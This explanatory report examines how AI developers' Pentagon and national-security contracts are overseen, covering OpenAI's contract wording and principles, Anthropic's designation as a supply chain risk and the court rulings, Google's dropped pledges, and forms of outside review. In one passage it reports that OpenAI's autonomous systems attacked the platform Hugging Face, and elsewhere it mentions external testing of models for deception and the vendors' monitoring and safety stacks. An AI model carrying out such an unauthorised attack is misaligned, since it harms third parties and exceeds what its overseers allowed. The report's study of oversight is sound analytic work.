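# External review of AI companies' own government and defence work

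## What does it mean for an AI company to accept oversight of its own government work?

In an external review, people whom a company neither employs nor directs examine its conduct. Auditors and safety inspectors do this in many industries. It is fairly new for AI developers, and it is hardest to arrange when the customer is an army, an intelligence service or a police force, because much of what a reviewer would want to read is secret.

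In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of the largest American AI developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts were for prototypes of AI tools, with uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Some of these developers argue in public that powerful AI needs oversight, so it is fair to ask whether they mean this to include oversight of themselves.

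On 18 August 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* that "more capable systems require stronger oversight, and we apply that principle to ourselves". The sentence appears in an announcement about something else, a programme to help public bodies oversee how governments use AI. Over the following year, OpenAI plans to give these bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. It will work with officials to find where AI could make their work easier, and it will consult civil society groups and technical experts. It will also pilot tools that let an authorised reviewer examine a decision that AI contributed to, including the system's inputs and outputs and the other software it used. The participating institution keeps control of the evidence and findings, and only authorised government officials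 may see them.

Three principles guide the programme. AI should strengthen human and institutional judgement, not replace it. Authorised overseers should be able to trace how AI contributed to a decision, with classified and private information still protected. Oversight bodies should also use AI themselves, because people checking by hand cannot keep up with systems that run at machine speed. The last principle makes OpenAI a supplier to both the overseers and the agencies they oversee. The company promises tools that work with other vendors' models "where feasible", which reduces the concern about this dual role but does not remove it. The programme's funding is also small. Its $5 million, part of it in credits, is a fortieth of the ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract.

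OpenAI will help institutions that oversee the government, but it leaves the oversight itself to elected officials and the public bodies set up for that purpose. This position is defensible, since few people would want a private firm to decide which military operations go ahead, but it does not address who oversees OpenAI.

The only support the announcement offers on that question is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. The company reviews advanced models before release, monitors them afterwards and studies incidents. These measures don't cover the terms on which OpenAI sells to an army, or whether anyone outside the company reads those terms. In an earlier statement on national security, OpenAI wrote just as broadly that all uses of AI, especially by governments, should be subject to oversight, but that sentence doesn't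 name an overseer.

### The model, the contract and the company

Much of the confusion comes from using one word, oversight, for the review of three different things.

A reviewer can examine the model, the contract or the model's use under it, or the company's own conduct. A review of the model covers what it can do, whether it deceives its users, and whether its refusals hold up under pressure. A review of the contract or use covers what the customer has agreed not to do and whether the customer keeps to it. A review of the company's conduct covers how it decided to sign, what it knew at the time, whether management overruled staff objections, and whether its public account matches the documents.

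A good result on one of these carries no information about the other two. Outside review of the model is the first case. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the GPT-5 tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If these groups found a model honest in every test they ran, that finding would be equally true whether the buyer was a hospital or a unit that picks targets.

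Readers learn just as little about the model from contract terms. OpenAI published part of its February 2026 agreement for classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The text cites a Pentagon directive under which AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing, but it doesn't show how the model performs in those tests. Developers may not know how their products were used, either. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

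Oversight can also cover the company's own conduct, which people most easily forget because a company selling software seems to do nothing after the sale. Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its strategy for adopting AI, brief it on how they expected their models to develop, and run simulated crises with its staff. OpenAI's February amendment adds that company engineers may work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Outsiders could not judge whether a company behaves well in that role by testing its models or limiting how customers use them. The contracts also have the companies forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment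 would serve the public better.

Assessing a company's models can overlap with assessing its conduct. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitors cover everything it runs and how it reacts to worrying behaviour. An assessor who accepts that argument will already be looking at how the company behaves when it builds and runs models. But a company can be scrupulous about that and careless about its customers, or the other way round.

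### How a model reaches a defence customer

What anyone can review depends a good deal on where the model runs and who put it there.

The simplest case is cloud deployment, in which the model runs on servers that the developer operates or can access, and the customer sends requests over a network. The developer also runs a safety stack, which includes trained refusals, classifiers that flag forbidden requests, and monitoring of use. OpenAI describes its February agreement as cloud-only. It says that it keeps control of the safety stack, that staff with security clearances stay involved, and that the arrangement lets it verify for itself that the customer respects its red lines, the uses it will not support for anyone. It contrasts this with edge deployment, in which the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone.

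An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside. A model installed there stays the same until someone carries in a new version, and the developer cannot monitor or correct it remotely. Governments also run clouds on closed networks, so calling a deployment "cloud" does not show whether the vendor can monitor it. That depends on whether the vendor's monitoring tools, and people who can read their output, are inside the network. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in some highly sensitive environments.

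Some contractors, called integrators, build another company's model into their own systems. The best-known case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in its operations. Maven included Anthropic's models until the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models months before, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Maven users by then had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Integrators make review harder because of how the contracts are arranged, as much as because of secrecy. The developer's agreement may be with the integrator and the integrator's with the government, so a reviewer who reads only the developer's contracts with public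 agencies would miss the model altogether.

One developer can be present in several of these ways at once. GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists drafting documents and doing research as typical tasks. An official who uses the platform complained to Vincent that it doesn't allow agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) or a link to an inbox. A reviewer who assessed Gemini on GenAI.mil would therefore learn little about the same model on a classified network with fewer restraints.

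Models also change quickly. In a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of having the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A three-month review would describe a model that the customer had already replaced.

The same memorandum contains the contract term behind most of the 2026 disputes. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, directed officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military applications. Customers ordinarily accept the developer's usage policy, which lists things they may not do with the product. Under "any lawful use", the law is the only limit. According to Defense One (2026), this means a use of AI has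 to meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher standard for machines.

A contract that permits all lawful uses lets the customer's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what is lawful. It also allows anything the law does not yet prohibit. For example, a government agency may not need a warrant to buy records of people's movements from a company. OpenAI's February contract permits "all lawful purposes" and then lists restrictions, several of which refer back to existing law. Restrictions of that kind give the vendor a remedy under the contract if the government breaks the law, but they forbid nothing that was already legal. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, which expressly covers data bought on the market and so can restrict more than the law does.

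On 5 June 2026 President Trump further strengthened the government's position as a customer with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is addressed to the attorney general and the heads of the CIA and FBI, among others, so it reaches well beyond the armed forces. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, a company may not disable, degrade or modify an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's prior agreement. Published accounts differ on a second provision, which covers ending contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of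 AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes termination for companies that "wish to limit" it, either for default, which treats the vendor as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which needs no fault. If the law firm's reading is right, a company might lose its contract for requesting a single limit, without a pattern of refusals.

### Forms the commitment can take

A company can show that it accepts oversight in at least eight ways. Six questions help to compare them: who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, what they see, what they can stop, who learns the result, and how the arrangement can be undone.

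Public answers to all six are rare, but one recent review of models comes close. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, set out the terms on which Transluce staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. Transluce picks the assessors, and OpenAI must approve them. OpenAI pays no fee, though it covers computing, devices and desks. The assessors see a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The terms give them no power to block a model's release. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and results on unreleased models stay out of the public version. The full version goes to the Safety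 and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The pilot ends automatically after six weeks. Both sides intend a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.

Outsiders can dispute terms this explicit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce had itself written that its access was not comparable to an employee's.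 Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publish the limits of their access as an essential condition. That seems sensible, because readers need to know what evaluators were not allowed to see before they can take it into account.

The table below gives the usual answers for each form of commitment when government work is under review. The forms are ordered roughly from weak to strong, by how much of the judgement is left to people outside the company. Ordering them by legal force would give a different result, because a court can enforce a contract clause but an outside adviser's opinion isn't binding.

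| Form | Who appoints the reviewers | Who pays | What they see | What they can stop | Who learns the result | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published principle | Management; its own staff apply the text | The company | Whatever staff already see | Deals that management agrees to decline | Staff; the public gets only the text | The company rewrites it |
| Contract clause | No separate reviewers; each party watches the other | Each party for itself | The vendor's logs, where its systems reach | The contract, through termination | The two parties | Amendment, expiry or termination |
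| Internal review body | Directors | The company | Internal papers | Whatever its charter allows | Directors and management | A vote of the board |
| Outside adviser | Management | Usually the company | What management shows | Nothing | Management | The engagement ends |
| Commissioned investigation | The company, sometimes from a short list | The company, or the investigator's own funders | Records within an agreed scope | Nothing | The company first, the public after redaction | It ends with the report; the company need not order another |
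| Standing external board | The company at first, later perhaps the board itself | The company, best through a trust | Cases within its charter | Matters on which its decisions bind | The public, as far as secrecy allows | The company stops paying or changes the charter |
| Assessed membership of an industry scheme | The scheme | Members, through fees | Evidence that the standard calls for | The member's right to claim compliance | The scheme, and the public if it publishes | The company resigns |
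| Support for binding law | The state, once a law exists | Taxpayers | Whatever the law compels | Whatever the law forbids | Whoever the law names | Before enactment, by silence; afterwards, by repeal |

A company can easily adopt or abandon published principles. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI promises to judge each opportunity through a set process and to build up a body of precedents from past decisions. It will share those precedents internally, within legal and security limits, so outsiders can read the rule but can't check how OpenAI applied it. AI companies have a poor record of keeping earlier promises. The Intercept recalls that OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and that Google dropped a comparable ban a year later.

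A contract clause is a real advance because it binds both parties, but the public is not one of them. The February amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out its entire text before releasing the document. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, which proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts on classified work. The remedy for a breach is also blunt. OpenAI wrote in February that, as with any contract, it could terminate if the government broke the terms. Little more than three months later, the presidential memorandum barred disabling systems that soldiers rely on. It is unclear how a vendor would terminate its contract while leaving its model running.

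Internal review bodies can have considerable formal powers. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, the agreements that allowed it let the company's Safety and Security Committee oversee safety and security decisions and require the company to reduce risks. A government contract falls within that remit only if someone classes it as a safety or security decision. The committee is part of the Foundation's board, and nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical publication. The committee's decisions are also not public. Both facts can make it hard for a committee like this to convince outsiders, even though it can know far more than they do.

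An outside adviser brings limited independence. OpenAI engaged David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, while it was writing its July principles. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), Kris was to help run the process and give his independent judgement. The announcement does not include his advice or indicate whether the company followed it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would join as a senior counselor to advise on modernising national security and to help its teams understand what security institutions need. Although this role may resemble Kris's, it should not count as review because its purpose is to help OpenAI serve its customer better.

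An investigation starts from a question of fact, usually after something has gone wrong, and ends in a report. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two outside evaluators investigated the attack. Their technical contact inside the company was Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later fired along with two other employees who worked on safety, NPR reports. The firing may have had nothing to do with the investigation, but it shows how much an investigator depends on people whose jobs the company controls. The investigation also concerned a failure of models and safeguards, and a company might not invite the same scrutiny of a dispute with a government customer.

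The best-known standing board is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on platforms such as Facebook. One of its founding members describes it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The Board's decisions on individual cases bind the company, as when it overturned the removal of an anti-scam video that Taiwanese authorities had posted. Its broader recommendations are not binding, but a committee of the Board tracks and publishes Meta's responses to them. The essay, which gives an insider's view, holds that dependence on Meta's money has not compromised the Board, but it still calls for an industry-wide fund. The model would need changes before it could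 cover weapons or surveillance, because reviewers can look at a Facebook post but would need a clearance from the customer to review a classified contract.

In an industry scheme, the company joins a body that sets a standard, submits to checks against it, and risks suspension or expulsion. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) distinguishes this from voluntary review, in which a company and a government exchange information about risks. It argues that accountability requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and some way of comparing conduct with stated commitments. BBB National Programs has an interest in the argument because it runs such schemes in advertising and privacy, but the distinction is useful and rules out some weaker arrangements. For example, the Pentagon told OpenAI that it planned a working group of AI developers,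 cloud providers and its own officials. OpenAI calls it a forum for dialogue, and no one in such a forum assesses the members.

Support for binding law could lead to the strongest form of oversight, because a statute would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would not lose contracts to a less careful one, and no vendor could withdraw from it. Until a legislature acts, however, it is the weakest form, because it commits the company to nothing. OpenAI said in July that it backs legislative efforts to set safeguards around some of the highest-risk military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it has not made its own sales conditional on their passage. Support can also come with conditions. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* favours a comprehensive federal framework for the risks of the most advanced models and, once it is in place, would have it preempt,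 or displace, state laws on the same risks. Whether this would increase or reduce oversight depends on how strict the federal rules are.

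## What limits did AI developers set on military use, and did they hold in 2026?

Anthropic set its two limits on military use before the dispute over them began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. This history comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out largely undisputed facts.

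The Pentagon accepted both limits for some time. While they were in force, its security agency cleared Anthropic to support top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon signed a two-year prototype agreement with the company in July 2025.

The dispute began that autumn over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued mainly on technical grounds. Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a model used for surveillance might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

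Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 made the department's negotiating position policy for every vendor and set a 180-day deadline for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The procurement law scholar Tillipman argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the order may affect more than contract wording. Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints", which can be read to cover refusals that a developer has trained into a model. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, later proposed a clause to stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies.

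Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Judge Lin later remarked that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

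Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade the military's suppliers to do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still writing to Amodei about draft contract language: "I think we are very close here."

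### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth objected in principle to a supplier deciding how armed forces fight. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal, makes the point more calmly. It says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

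The department also worried about a practical problem. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". One of the two grounds he later gave for this was a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, a military customer's objection is understandable, because an officer in the middle of an operation may not have time to call a supplier.

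His other ground was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling, press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

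The evidence supports only part of this. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before use. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. In court the government backed away from the idea of a back door and relied instead on a loss of trust. A weaker form of the worry remains, because Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and armies want to upgrade.

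### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case under the narrower law, section 3252 of the statutes that govern the armed forces. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also held that the government had punished the company for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. She did not question the department's freedom to choose its vendors.

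The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the case under the broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the argument that Anthropic has no remote switch by saying that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

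Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the different statutes they applied, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But the rulings conflict on free speech. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against criticism, while the majority found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

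Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" requires deception because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and that a vendor that openly enforces its own terms has not deceived anyone. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation. While the majority's reading stands, any company that follows an outside reviewer's advice to hold out for a restriction in a defence contract risks exclusion from the military's supply chain.

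On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. By early December 2026 the court had not announced a decision, nor the two sides a new agreement.

The exclusion has stayed in force throughout, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend it. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimates its losses at billions of dollars. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to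 other models, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A win on rehearing might therefore restore Anthropic's eligibility without bringing back the work.

The rest of the government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a threat. Judge Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Curi reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) that the Pentagon had to reaffirm the blacklisting in September after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

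### The wording of OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's designation. It named three red lines and published some of the contract's wording on 28 February, with additions on 2 March. The published wording is narrower than each of the red lines.

| Red line as OpenAI announced it | Wording in the contract | What the wording leaves open |
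|---|---|---|
| No use to direct autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance | Information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task |
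| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities" | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The weapons clause depends on the Pentagon's own policy. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, and in June the president told Hegseth to issue a new version, within 90 days according to The Next Web. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change cannot loosen the limits. The published extract gives the directive's date, January 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Another part of the contract may fix the date for both sentences. Tillipman wrote that without the full agreement the public cannot tell how this freeze works.

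Tillipman also questioned the surveillance language of 2 March, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and lists several of them. A reader could take that phrase as support for the ban or as a condition on it. If it is a condition, any surveillance that the law permits is still allowed. Tillipman leans towards this second reading because the two companies set their limits differently. Anthropic reportedly wanted flat prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI defined similar limits by reference to law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets.

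Her other doubt concerns the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign official's contacts, the answer might include a dozen Americans whom nobody set out to monitor. Whether the ban applies then depends on how someone describes the task, and the published text does not define domestic surveillance. An added sentence prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", so it also depends on intent.

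OpenAI also reported that the department had promised that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This would be a substantial limit, but it does not appear in the sentences OpenAI quoted from the contract, so its legal force is unclear.

If the two sides disagree about what is lawful, the government acts on its own view before the dispute is resolved. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working and seek a remedy afterwards, generally in money. Many AI deals appear to be "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside those rules, in which the parties have only the dispute procedures they wrote into the agreement. Tillipman did not know which type OpenAI had signed. Documents that The Intercept later obtained show the February terms as an amendment to OpenAI's July 2025 prototype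 deal. Anthropic's deal in the same programme was an other transaction, so OpenAI's probably is too.

OpenAI's defence rests more on technical control than on the wording. It says that it has kept control of its safety stack, while other developers loosened their technical guardrails for national security work and relied on usage policies. The argument has some merit, whether or not OpenAI can verify as much as it claims. Tillipman agrees that technical control may be the most meaningful protection available, because it can stop a forbidden use as it happens.

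She then asks which term prevails if the safety stack blocks something that "all lawful purposes" would allow. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the stack. Altman sounded less certain when he told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Two of the documents released to The Intercept indicate that the department had asked OpenAI to minimise its models' refusals. Both parties said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such term.

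In the June presidential memorandum, the White House tells agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of AI that the agencies have adopted. A classifier that blocks requests looks like such a capability. An agency could presumably use its power of prior approval to accept a vendor's safety systems in advance, but the vendor's control would then depend on the agency's consent.

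### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

OpenAI published its principles for national security partnerships on 8 July 2026, the day the 180 days in Hegseth's memorandum ran out. The principles cover work with police as well as armies, and they apply to the existing Pentagon contract.

Parts of the principles are more exact than the February red lines. OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance to include inferring people's sensitive traits to disadvantage them, retaliating against them for exercising their rights, and fabricating evidence. It rules out automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. It also adds an exclusion to the February list for uses that evade legal duties or oversight, including war crimes and attempts to get around elections or audits.

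The principles are looser on weapons. In February OpenAI said nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In July it said it would not support the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", and explained that a person need not approve every action. People may instead decide beforehand what type of target a system may engage, where, and for how long. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but they get heightened scrutiny.

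OpenAI says the February restrictions are consistent with the new principles. Strictly speaking they can be, since a contract may be stricter than the policy behind it. But many people would call a system an autonomous weapon if officers set the target type and the area and software did the rest. Readers of the February announcement could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's models would never direct such a system, but the July text does not rule that out. The July text is also closer to the wording the contract had from the start.

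OpenAI expects to build up precedents, which it calls "case law". Courts earn trust in their case law by publishing their reasons, so that outsiders can criticise them and the losing side can appeal. OpenAI will keep its precedents inside the company, and it does not say who makes the decisions or whether anyone can contest them.

OpenAI's principles give no outsider, including David Kris, a role in applying them. They do set one demanding condition, that OpenAI should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". For high-risk work, the appropriate actors it has in mind are government officials with the authority and access to oversee the customer. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition in a given deal.

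### Google's pledges and its classified deal

Google had given up its main limits before the dispute began. In 2018, it published AI principles after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, then a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed both pledges in February 2025, five months before it signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon. It could do so without anyone else's consent because it had written the principles alone.

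The Intercept reported that the 2025 agreement called for Google to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars for the military on "responsible AI". In April 2026, Google reached another deal, this one for classified work. Its terms are publicly known only through reports, which say the deal states that certain uses "should not" happen but gives Google no veto over what the government does with the models.

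The choice of verb matters because "should not" usually expresses an expectation, which would make a breach hard for a company to prove. Lawyers who want a prohibition normally write "shall not", as OpenAI and the Pentagon did in their March amendment. Without a veto, Google would also have no clear right to intervene if it thought the government had gone too far. The deal fits Hegseth's demand that vendors leave lawful decisions to the department. It is also part of the background to researcher Alex Turner's proposal for a body to review Google's government contracts.

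### What bound each company, and who could check

Anthropic was bound by its own usage policy and by its leaders' willingness to lose the customer. The policy held in that the company never agreed to give it up, but only the department and its contractors could have checked whether the military followed it. Judge Lin's order describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

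The military went on using Claude after the ban. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the model was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system. If a person approved each proposal, this use may well have stayed within Anthropic's limits, which covered fully autonomous weapons, but outsiders can't tell how closely people examined the proposals. In their 2025 agreements, all four companies had also agreed to refine their models for areas that included "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that these contracts cast some doubt on the limits developers say they have placed on the Pentagon.

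Under pressure, OpenAI tightened its language on surveillance and later loosened its language on weapons. The February deal came together in a few days, and Altman admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI tightened the surveillance clause within three days of the deal, a change Tillipman attributes to this backlash rather than to any formal review. This supports publishing contract terms, because critics could not have attacked wording they had never seen. The looser language on weapons came four months later, in a policy document, after the protests. The people best placed to check OpenAI's compliance are its own cleared employees and the department, which is the party under restriction.

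Google had the weakest limits on military use in 2026. Its management could drop its 2018 pledges at any time, and the reported terms of its April deal give it little it can enforce. Those terms are also the hardest for outsiders to examine, because neither Google nor the government has published them.

Most of what the public knows about these contracts comes from litigation. Anthropic's suit revealed Michael's memo and three months of emails, and The Intercept had to sue for the contract papers. Judge Lin's review was about as independent as a review can be, and she could compel the government to produce its reasons. But she examined only how the government had treated Anthropic. Neither side asked her whether Anthropic had been right to sign, or whether anyone had used Claude in breach of its terms.

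## How does outside review differ from a published safety framework?

AI developers already publish one kind of check on themselves, a safety framework for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI based its claim to oversee itself on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework. Some laws now require such frameworks, but the companies began writing them voluntarily.

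### From a test to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first sets out how the company chooses which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, the harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to repair. Three areas meet these tests: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

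Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

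Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and has the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the model scores above a preset mark, it may have reached a threshold, and OpenAI can then add slower tests, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a report on the safeguards, which lists each way the harm could occur, the protection against it, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

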